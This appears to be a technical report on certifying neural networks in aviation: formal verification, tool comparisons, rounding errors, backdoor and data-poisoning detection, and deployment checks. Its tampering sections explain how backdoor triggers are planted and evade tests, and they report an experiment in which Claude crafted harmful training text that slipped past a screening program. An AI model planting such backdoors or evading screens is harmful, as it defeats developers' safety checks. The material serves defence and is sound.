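The team first had to express "fails to turn away" in a form that the verifier, Marabou, accepts. The minimum distance was 2,000 metres, and they wanted to know whether the network would let the distance shrink further in the next second. The rate at which it shrinks depends on cosines of angles, but Marabou handles only linear conditions. For two aircraft at the same speed, however, the question reduces to whether the network's turn is smaller than the difference between the two headings, which is a linear condition. The aircraft could turn by at most three degrees per second, so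 the team examined only cases where such a turn could determine whether the distance shrank.

Marabou found violations for every sampled direction of the other aircraft, probably because simulated encounters seldom reached this boundary with such similar headings, so the network had little training there. An ordinary test set drawn from the same simulator would probably have missed the fault. The team also found a point where a small change in the inputs switched the command from a strong left turn to a right turn, which could make the aircraft swing from side to side. Developers can add such counterexamples to the training data.

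Collins Aerospace has applied the method to maintenance networks that estimate how much longer a component will last. In ForMuLA, a 2023 project with EASA, the company proposed formal methods as a likely way to meet a set of certification objectives. Its networks are checked for three kinds of property. Stability means that sensor readings slightly different from a recorded case shouldn't change the estimate much. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain readings rise. The third kind requires the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the readings lie within given ranges. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 problems based on these networks, and 17 of the properties were false.

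Airbus engineers have studied the stability of surrogate networks, which replace slow engineering simulations. One such network predicts the stress in an aircraft part from the loads on it. The engineers ran quick methods first and used slower, more exact ones only for the cases still undecided, which reduced the total computing time.

The arrival predictor would suit this approach better than the traffic camera. If one aircraft has further to fly than another and everything else is equal, the predictor should not give it an earlier landing time. An engineer can write that as an inequality between the outputs of two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the distance left to fly. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new standard language for such properties, allows one property to refer to several networks. Commercial software is also starting to include verifiers. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark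 for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for the company's 2026 release.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

Each property so far concerns a single decision. A network could meet all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision a minute later, because every command changes the situation it faces next. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, dealt with part of this problem by checking the networks' advisories against regions in which an advisory is safe. A closed-loop proof goes further and follows the encounter from beginning to end:

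1. The engineer chooses a set of starting positions, such as every point within 100 metres of a given one.
2. The verifier works out every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the set.
3. For each of these advisories, a model of the aircraft's motion moves the whole set forward by one step.
4. The verifier repeats this until the aircraft have passed each other, and checks whether any of the sets includes a position where they are too close.

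If none does, no encounter that begins in the starting set can end in a collision, provided that the motion model is right.

ACAS Xu makes step 2 harder because each advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed the complete loop as a test problem for verifiers. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes proofs that cover the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude and the logic that switches between them. The proofs allowed for uncertainty about the aircraft's starting position and guaranteed its safety in every scenario proposed.

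That is a stronger result than any of the ten original properties, but it applies only to those scenarios. Long encounters are difficult to verify because the errors accumulate. If each step makes the set 2% wider than it should be, after 50 steps it is about 2.7 times too wide, and the verifier may report a collision that could never happen.

### Comparing the tools

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams entered thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams a year earlier. Marabou was not among the verifiers entered. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The main part had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit.

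| Tool | Developer | Main method | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | Straight-line bounds, branch and bound | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | A mixture of several methods | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA List, France | Simple geometric sets, branch and bound | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Logical search combined with bounds | 2,637 | 94 |
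| NNV | Vanderbilt University | Simple geometric sets | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Simple geometric sets, splitting | 1,776 | 1 |

An inspector should ask what kind of guarantee a tool's answer carries. NNV can calculate the exact set of outputs for smaller networks, but it also includes a method for large ones that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox, another entrant, may report that a property holds when sampling and optimisation have found no violation. Its developer describes those answers as unsound, so they are closer to a test result than a proof.

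Verification tools differ in speed even on easy problems. On the 45 ACAS Xu problems that PyRAT solved in under three seconds each, CORA took between two and eight seconds per problem. NNV took between 19 and 98 seconds per problem and failed to solve one.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. With so small a region, most neurons probably stay positive or stay at zero throughout it, and such neurons never need a split. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems for six image classifiers, and no other tool did better.

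Vibecheck's second place is surprising because AI wrote the code. Its developers at Stony Brook used Claude Code for two months, mostly with Opus 4.8. If a capable verifier takes two months to build, a regulator or an airline could have its own and use it to check an applicant's proofs. All the tools read networks and properties in standard formats, which makes such cross-checks easy. Two tools can still share an error if they share code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, calculates bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN.

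### Properties that nobody can write for images

The traffic camera's main requirement is to detect gliders, but no engineer can write down which combinations of pixels show a glider, which is largely why a network is needed. The usual substitute is to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same when every pixel can change by up to a small amount. This amount is often tiny. For example, one competition problem allows 1/255 of the brightness range, which is a single step in an ordinary digital image.

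Even if the developers proved this for all 10,000 of their images, the proofs wouldn't cover a glider that isn't in any of them. A passing cloud can also change thousands of pixels by far more than one step. Such proofs are useful evidence of robustness to sensor noise, but they don't show that the camera detects aircraft.

Cofer considers perception networks the hardest to verify because of their size and requirements. He proposes starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. He thinks formal methods could help to support approval of these networks even at level A, well above the draft industry standard's limit of level C. In his view, networks that process images cannot yet meet the same objectives.

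One way to write properties for a network that takes images is to put a generative network in front of it, trained to draw realistic images from a few numbers. The verifier then treats the two networks as one. Ladner and colleagues include an example with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. An engineer can therefore write properties in terms of position and heading. Nine tools gave the same answers to all 60 questions about whether the controller stays close to a simple formula, and in 59 cases it did.

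The proof covers only images that the generative network can produce. If the network can't produce images taken through a dirty lens because its training data had none, the proof doesn't cover them either. The problem is then in the data rather than the verifier, and developers have some ways to check data for gaps.

### Growth of computing time

Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier must check. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof turns any logic puzzle of a certain type into a question about a network by combining many small pieces. One such piece takes three inputs that are each 0 or 1 and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network would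 therefore solve all these puzzles quickly too.

Proof time depends as much on the size of the input region being checked as on the size of the network. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input value changes by up to 0.01 (in scaled units). For changes of up to 0.1, it took 4 hours.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, usually by including calculated bounds in the training error. This lowers accuracy somewhat, and the network can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, one of which classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly but is provably robust on only 66.0%. When α,β-CROWN was run on 60,000 problems for the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it left 2,994 unanswered after spending almost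 35 days of computing time on them.

An unanswered problem is not evidence that the property is false. The applicant can divide the region into smaller pieces, prove the property for as many as possible and list the rest. The inspector then knows which conditions still depend on tests, and the developers may decide to remove some of those conditions from the ODD.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complex programs and have bugs. Agate recorded 955 wrong answers in the 2026 competition, which its developer blames on a last-minute error in the code that prepares its counterexamples. Such a mistake is fairly harmless because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is much worse, and the competition's totals don't separate false proofs from bad counterexamples.

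False proofs are also harder to notice. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, a false proof counts as correct. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems involving small vision transformers, a type of image network, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the designers of the problem set had removed most of the cases with counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose tools that report false proofs. The competition therefore also includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples and logic puzzles with known answers.

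A more general remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the network in the first example, the certificate would contain the claim that no input gives y above 1, and a proof for each of two cases. In the first case, y = x₁ − x₂ with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, so y ≤ 1. The second case is the same with the inputs swapped. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, because the verifier has already found where to split.

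*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that checking a verifier's proofs is more practical than proving the verifier itself correct, because verifiers are large programs written for speed, while a checker can be small. The checker must be more reliable than the verifier, but Marabou's checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Researchers have since written a checker in a language that lets them prove the program correct, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind for neural networks.

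In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with a logic solver to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. Their tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases, but they note that only a handful of verifiers can produce proofs at all. The proofs can also be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the same group removed unnecessary steps, which made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

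The organisers of VNN-COMP eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm. These proofs could also reduce an aviation applicant's tool qualification work. If a trusted checker confirms every proof, the developers no longer rely on the verifier's unchecked output, so they might need to qualify only the small checker.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of almost every operation. The verifier Reluplex also used floating-point numbers, for speed. Katz and colleagues measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it became too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

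*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that how much this matters in practice depends on the network. He examined a fast method that calculates a limit on how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the winning score is ahead by 2, and the lead can shrink by at most 5 for each unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer.

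For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are smaller than the changes people normally test. He then altered one of the networks by adding a million to the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the final layer. With exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. In the common 32-bit format, however, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.30 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125.

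The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. Murray and two colleagues had earlier proved a certifier correct for real arithmetic, and its own calculations were exact. It still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, including 24 for which Murray found a similar image that the network classified differently. A developer is unlikely to produce such weights by accident, but someone with access to the model could do so on purpose.

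A simple precaution against rounding errors is to prove more than the requirement demands. The traffic camera's score is at least 0.526 throughout its region, and rounding in such a small network could not lower it to 0.5. For larger networks, a verifier can calculate the possible rounding error and add it to the margin. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Other researchers translate the network into C and verify that program, which also specifies details that the standard network format leaves open, such as the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues show that this order can matter, so anyone reporting a proof needs to state the arithmetic and the computer for which it holds.

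Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and still takes only milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate for which he had a counterexample, and it rejected few valid ones on all but one of the original image classifiers. He checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified.

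## Checking the training data and the model for tampering

Murray edited an image classifier's weights to mislead a certifier, and an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the change. An attacker who wants the network itself to fail would more often tamper with the training data, because the network then learns the fault along with its normal task.

### Where an alteration can enter

Several people and companies contribute to a model before its release, and each has a chance to alter it. For the traffic camera, the main entry points are these:

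| Entry point | Possible alteration | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Collected images | Someone removes the white gliders or adds doctored pictures | Source flight and hash of every image |
| Labels | A labelling contractor marks some aircraft as empty sky | Who changed each label, and when |
| Pre-trained model | The developers start from a downloaded network with hidden behaviour | Source, version and hash of the file |
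| Training code | Someone changes a program or library that the training uses | Version of every program in the run |
| Finished weights | An insider edits or swaps the file | Hash taken when training ended |

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of several of these routes. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started to find hidden behaviour in neural networks. Some large public image collections consist of links to many separate websites. When a website's address expires, a stranger can buy it and put different pictures there. An attacker can also upload an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name. At the Chinese company ByteDance, an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. The training data for large language models is even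 less controlled because, as the AI company Anthropic warns, anyone can publish text online that may end up in it.

An attacker could also change the network's structure, but this is easier to detect because a reviewer can compare the structure with the published design.

No one knows how often such tampering happens. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that no one had yet seen attackers use hidden triggers outside the laboratory. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) likewise found no known incidents of poisoning against self-driving cars. But a well-made alteration is hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that tampering is rare.

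### Why a backdoor passes every ordinary test

Crude data poisoning worsens a model's overall performance. If someone labelled a fifth of the aircraft in the camera's training images as empty sky, the model would miss many aircraft in the final test, and the developers would look for the cause. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* therefore considers such a model unlikely to reach production.

A backdoor is more dangerous because it doesn't affect ordinary results. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern, a colour filter over the whole image or a natural object. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would affect the system's usual work and make people suspicious.

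For example, suppose the small traffic camera had a third input that measures, from 0 to 1, how much of a blue square is visible on the other aircraft. A third neuron passes this value on with an output weight of −0.5. Without a blue square, the approaching aircraft scores 0.553 as before, and the camera warns the pilots. With a full blue square, it scores 0.053, and the camera does not warn them.

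No test image contains a blue square, so the third neuron always outputs zero and every test score is the same as the original network's. Any limit on the miss rate the developers calculate from the test would probably still hold for ordinary traffic, but an attacker can choose which aircraft carries a blue square. Testing on another 300,000 ordinary encounters wouldn't reveal the problem either.

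An engineer could easily find this third neuron, because it has no other purpose and never activates in the tests. In a real network, the hidden behaviour usually depends on many weights that also help detect aircraft.

Formal verification can find a backdoor if the region of inputs it checks includes the trigger. For the small network, a verifier that allowed any value of the third input would return the aircraft with the blue square as a counterexample. Verification could also help with the arrival predictor, whose inputs are mostly numbers. A proof that its predictions stay within a plausible range holds for every input in the region, including any secret combination an attacker has chosen there. Verification can't do the same for the full traffic camera, because nobody can write the property that the verifier would have to prove.

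### Records that let someone repeat the training

Since tests can't rule out a backdoor, developers need evidence of how the model was built. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at the US company Xwing collected such evidence for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. NASA sponsored the work.

They begin with five things that determine a network's answer: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished model, and the image. If training and inference are both deterministic, nothing else can affect the answer. Only the image changes during flight, so the developers can record the other four in advance. They did this as follows:

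1. **Collecting and labelling.** Cameras took pictures during flights. Software drew the first boxes around other aircraft, using radar and the positions that those aircraft broadcast. People then corrected the boxes with CVAT, a free labelling tool, and the system kept track of the changes.
2. **Tracking the data.** Nobody may change an image after it enters the collection. Labels and data sets can change, but each change creates a new version in Git, the system that programmers use to track code. Git copes badly with large collections of images, so the team used DVC (Data Version Control), a free tool that tracks them by their hashes and keeps the files themselves elsewhere.
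3. **Training.** The team switched on the deterministic mode of its training software, TensorFlow, and also made the preparation and grouping of the images deterministic. At the start of each run, a program recorded the versions of all code, data, libraries, graphics processors and drivers.
4. **Storing the model.** The model file goes into the records with its initial weights, random seeds, data sets and test results.

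With these records, someone can train the network again and get the same file, byte for byte. This doesn't happen by default, because a graphics processor does many additions at once, and their order can change from one run to the next. A different order causes small rounding differences, which can grow over thousands of training steps into visibly different weights.

Gariel and colleagues tried the process on a network already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They trained it for 50 rounds on 724 of their own images and tested it on 379, where it reached an average precision of 79%. They also divided the test images into four ranges of distance (0–375, 375–750, 750–1,115 and 1,115–1,500 metres) and found, as expected, that the network did better at closer range. The 379 images came from a series of encounters, so they contain far fewer than 379 independent trials.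 The team built the network only to demonstrate the process and did not propose it for certification.

The paper is mostly about traceability, but repeatable training is also a strong check for tampering. An inspector can retrain the network from the recorded ingredients on a separate computer and compare the hashes of the new and released weights. If they match, the released weights came from those ingredients and nobody edited them afterwards. If they differ, someone may have tampered with the model, or the second computer may have had a different graphics driver. The inspector should therefore compare the two computers' lists of software versions first.

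The second computer should get its software from a separate source. If both computers use the same altered library, they will produce the same altered model, so the hashes will match. The computing power needed to repeat training varies greatly. A run on 724 images is easy to repeat, but the MLEAP Consortium lacked the hardware to retrain its large speech networks.

### What a matching hash leaves open

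A hash or signature can reveal only changes made after someone created it, not whether the file had already been tampered with. If someone deleted the images of white gliders before the developers first added the dataset to DVC, every later hash comparison would succeed, and so would the signature check when an engineer installs the model.

Developers can narrow this gap by recording the hashes as early as possible, ideally when they copy the images from the aircraft. Access records then show who could have changed the data before and after that point. If a second person must approve every change to the labels, one dishonest employee cannot alter them alone. Gariel and colleagues would prefer an independent party to collect the final test images, to keep the test data independent. This would also stop someone who tampers with the training images from adjusting the test to match.

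Outside components are harder to check. Xwing's network, for example, started from COCO-trained weights. The records can show exactly which weights the team used, but not how their makers produced them. Reese and colleagues cite *BadNets*, the first study of backdoors in image classifiers, which found that a backdoor can survive when developers retrain a model for a new task. The camera's developers could avoid this risk by starting from random weights, but they would then probably need many more images of their own.

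An inventory of components at least limits the damage. It lists every outside model, data set, program and library, with its source, version and hash. If someone later discovers that a public model had a backdoor, the developers can look up within minutes which of their products were based on it. Xwing's list of versions already contains much of this information for a single training run.

### Screening the training data

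Software can look for suspicious examples before training. The simplest approach flags outliers, which are images that differ strongly from the rest or whose labels don't fit their content. This finds careless poisoning, but a skilled attacker needs very few examples. Reese and colleagues report successful attacks that altered 1% of the training data and, in some settings, only 0.005%. In a collection of 200,000 images, 0.005% is ten. A reviewer who checks a random 2,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing any of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

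A reviewer may also see nothing wrong with a poisoned image. In *clean-label* poisoning, every altered example has a correct label and looks normal, and the harm comes from its effect on training. Software that looks for outliers will also flag many unaltered images, such as one of a white glider at sunset. Developers who delete every outlier may remove the rare conditions that they worked hardest to collect.

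Another approach uses the trained network to examine its own training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) compares how strongly the neurons respond to each training example. Pictures with the same label should mostly produce similar activity. Suppose an attacker added pictures of aircraft with blue squares and labelled them "empty sky". These pictures would probably still activate neurons that respond to wings, so they would form a separate group from the real pictures of sky. An engineer can then look at any separate group, which may have an innocent cause, such as a dirty lens.

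Two studies from late 2026 make it harder to rely on screening. The first, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), found that poisoned data can seem harmless until someone adds clean data. The researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and 500 poisoned pictures of 0 to 4. Each poisoned picture had a white patch in the corner and was labelled "7". When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

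The likely explanation is that, from the poisoned examples alone, the network could learn either that the digits 0 to 4 are labelled "7" or that anything with a patch is labelled "7". The clean pictures of 0 to 4 rule out the first, so the network learns the second, which is the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues support this explanation with a simple regression model.

They found the same effect in a language model. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a copy without the German instruction, written for other users or for nobody in particular, the trained model answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael. Reading the data would not have helped, because none of the lists contained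 a German word.

The camera's developers therefore cannot clear a doubtful batch of images by training a trial model on that batch alone. They need to test the batch together with the rest of the data, and repeat the test when they add more data.

In the second study, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training text that would give a small research model harmful tendencies and still pass a screening program similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the program, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment used text, so it is weak evidence of how well screens for images work. But the practice clearly helped Claude, so developers have good reason to limit who can run their screening program and to log each use.

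### Inspecting the finished model

An air navigation service provider that buys an arrival predictor may receive the model without its training data. TrojAI focused on this situation, and its teams mostly used two methods.

*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the camera, a program could take 200 pictures of aircraft that the network detects and search for the smallest single mark that makes the network miss the aircraft in all of them. The search follows slopes, like the search for failures in single images. If the network has no backdoor, the mark might have to cover most of each aircraft. If a few pixels are enough, the network may have a backdoor. For a network with many possible answers, the program repeats the search for each answer and looks for one that needs a much smaller mark than the others.

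The method assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. Reese and colleagues add that it needs a lot of computation and has difficulty with triggers that resemble normal parts of a scene or with several triggers for the same answer.

In *weight analysis*, a program calculates statistics from the model's weights, such as their averages and largest values, without running the model. It then compares them with the same statistics from other models, some of which were deliberately altered. This is fast and works best on small networks, but it needs a set of comparable models, which the buyer of a single arrival predictor doesn't have. Inspection is much easier if the inspector knows which public model the developers started from, because the inspector can then compare the old and new weights directly.

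In *Explaining poisoned AI models*, Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2025) compared altered and unaltered models from TrojAI by measuring how they use their internal units, from single units up to the whole network. These measurements may help to explain a backdoor after someone has found it.

### What TrojAI's detectors achieved

The US standards institute NIST ran the TrojAI tests. In each round, the teams received example models and submitted a program, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The table gives results for trigger inversion in some of the rounds.

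| Round | Task of the models | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 0.61 to 0.93, depending on the team |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying street signs | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text | 1.00 (two teams) |

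AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It differs from the detection rate, which depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. If the scores of clean and altered models followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 would find about 80% of altered models at a false alarm rate of 5%, and one with an AUC of 0.93 would find about 67%.

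The two rounds on finding objects are the most relevant to the traffic camera. Their results are good, but they probably overstate how well a detector would do against a real attacker, because the teams had examples of the kinds of alteration they had to find. Also, when the evaluators ran detectors from three of the image rounds on models from the other two, many did much worse than on their own round, although one team's entries became more general over time.

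The perfect scores for text models also depended on reliable triggers. TrojAI had included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might accept a trigger that works 80% of the time if it makes the backdoor much harder to find.

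A tampering detector may also raise an alarm about a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that some clean models had "natural trojans", cues learned by accident that work like triggers. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. The aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter seems to have had the same kind of weakness.

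### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector finds 90% of altered models and raises a false alarm for 5% of clean ones. That is better than the bell-curve estimate for either object-finding round. Suppose also that one model in 1,000 has been altered, which is a guess. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
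| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. The detector is still useful because a model that triggers no alarm has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having been altered, down from 1 in 1,000 before the check.

The same detector would look far better in a competition. Half of the models in TrojAI's street-sign training set (144 of 288) were altered, and at that rate about 95% of the detector's alarms would be right.

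A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 24% if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Their mistakes will often be related, because an accidental cue in a clean model can mislead both.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not to accuse the supplier. Trigger inversion is particularly helpful because it produces a candidate trigger, which the developers can add to new pictures to see whether it works. They can also search the training images for anything similar and repeat the training from their records. If the candidate turns out to be a dark speck that looks like dirt on the lens, they have probably found unintended behaviour rather than tampering, and they should correct it anyway.

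### Repairing a suspect model

Removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the network is difficult. One method, *pruning*, removes neurons or weights that seem to serve only the backdoor, like the third neuron in the small traffic camera. Another method retrains the network on data the developers trust. A more drastic version first trains the network on random labels, to erase both the original task and the backdoor, and then retrains it on a small set of correct examples.

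TrojAI measured a repair by two things: how much less often the trigger works and how much of the normal accuracy survives. One team compared three methods on a round of image classifiers:

| Method | Trigger still works | Accuracy of altered models on normal images | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
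| Correcting the activity of neurons | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters because most flagged models are clean, and pruning every flagged model as a precaution would ruin many good networks. The two better methods rely on a helper network that the team trained on models with known backdoors and on examples of their triggers. A developer facing an unknown attack would have no such examples and should expect worse results.

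Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean. A repair also changes the weights, so in aviation the developers would have to repeat their tests and proofs. If they have trustworthy data and records, it seems better to discard the suspect model and train a new one.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can also leave the model alone and deliberately alter its input to cause a wrong answer. Such an input is called an adversarial input. One example was the combination of growth and a slight drop in contrast that turned off the small traffic camera's correct warning. Hashes, access records and repeated training can't reveal such an attack, because the model is exactly the one the developers approved.

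Two experiments with stop signs show that an attack on an ordinary network and an attack through a backdoor can look similar from outside. Gariel and colleagues cite one in which researchers altered a real stop sign so that an ordinary network misread it. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes another, in which a network had a backdoor triggered by a sticker and mistook a stop sign bearing that sticker for a 100 km/h speed limit sign. In the first experiment, the researchers had to find a change that exploited a weakness the network already had. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any trigger but must first get access to the data, the training or the weights.

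The same survey covers experiments closer to aviation. Researchers have planted backdoors in networks that classify satellite images, including some with triggers that people can't see. Others have attacked the software that determines where a group of drones runs its computing tasks. These experiments show that such attacks are possible on overhead images and in multi-aircraft systems, but a system that detects traffic with a camera may behave differently.

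Gariel and colleagues are not very worried about adversarial inputs to a camera like theirs, because nobody in the open sky can systematically change large parts of the image. That argument is reasonable for attacks that need to alter every pixel, but it is less reassuring for a pattern painted on the other aircraft, because that aircraft may be the only part of the image that matters.

Developers can make such attacks harder by including adversarial images in the training, and they can prove local robustness for small changes. Neither measure would remove a backdoor triggered by a larger change. The arrival predictor uses flight plans and weather data from many organisations, so an attacker who can send false data could mislead it without painting anything. The most damaging false data is easiest to find with a copy of the model, so the developers have a reason to keep the weights secret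 as well as unchanged, although an attacker could still practise on a similar network.

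## Checking that the installed network is the one that was verified

Before the traffic camera's model can run aboard the aircraft, the developers export the weights, often shrink them, turn the network into program code and compile it. Each step can change the network's outputs. The developers can't check the conversion by comparing hashes, because even a perfectly converted file has a different hash from the original.

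### What each step can change

| Step | What may change the output | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Export to an exchange format | Two programs define the same operation differently | Run the same inputs through both versions |
| Compression | Weights lose digits | Repeat the final test, or compare the difference with a set margin |
| Code generation | A misplaced layer, or a number too large for its format | Qualified generator or review, plus bounds on intermediate values |
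| Compilation | The compiler merges or reorders calculations | Compare outputs on the real processor |
| Loading | A damaged, outdated or swapped file | Check the signature and version |
| Execution | Memory errors or late answers | Error-correcting memory, repeated checks, timing analysis |

An export can go wrong without an error message. The training programs Keras and PyTorch both offer max pooling, which divides an image into small squares and keeps the largest value in each. When the squares don't fit the image, Keras adds extra cells at the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch adds them equally on opposite sides (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*). An exporter that applies one rule in place of the other can shift every square by a pixel. Developers can avoid this by adding the extra cells in a separate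 step of the model.

Compression usually means *quantisation*, which stores numbers with fewer digits so that the network needs less memory and often runs faster. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) used 16-bit versions of a drone detector to help meet time limits such as 50 milliseconds per detection. Too much rounding can undo what the network learned. For example, if the developers of the small traffic camera rounded its six weights to one decimal place, 0.540 would become 0.5 and 1.015 would become 1.0. All six weights would return to their values before the training step, and the camera would again miss the approaching aircraft.

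Compilers usually cause much smaller differences. For example, a compiler may use fused multiply-add, an instruction on many processors that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only once, at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.05 × 1.05 − 1.10. If it rounds after each operation, 1.1025 becomes 1.10 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only once, the answer is 0.0025, which is more accurate but differs from the answer of a training computer that rounded twice.

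### Exact and approximate replication

To deal with these differences, the draft industry standard, ED-324, uses a written description of the trained model as the specification for the installed version. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, the goal in the drafts is for the aircraft's computer to reproduce exactly what the model did in training. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider that too strict for many projects. In their reading, the installed model may give slightly different outputs as long as it meets every requirement the original met. EASA asks applicants to show that the conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that any later change of processor calls for a new impact analysis.

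Exact replication means that the installed network gives the same output as the trained model, down to the last bit. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) aimed for this in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, using a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight measurements. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, across two avionics processors. Eight matched the trained model on every test input. The ninth differed because its compiler used fused multiply-add, but it matched once the team turned on the compiler's strict mode.

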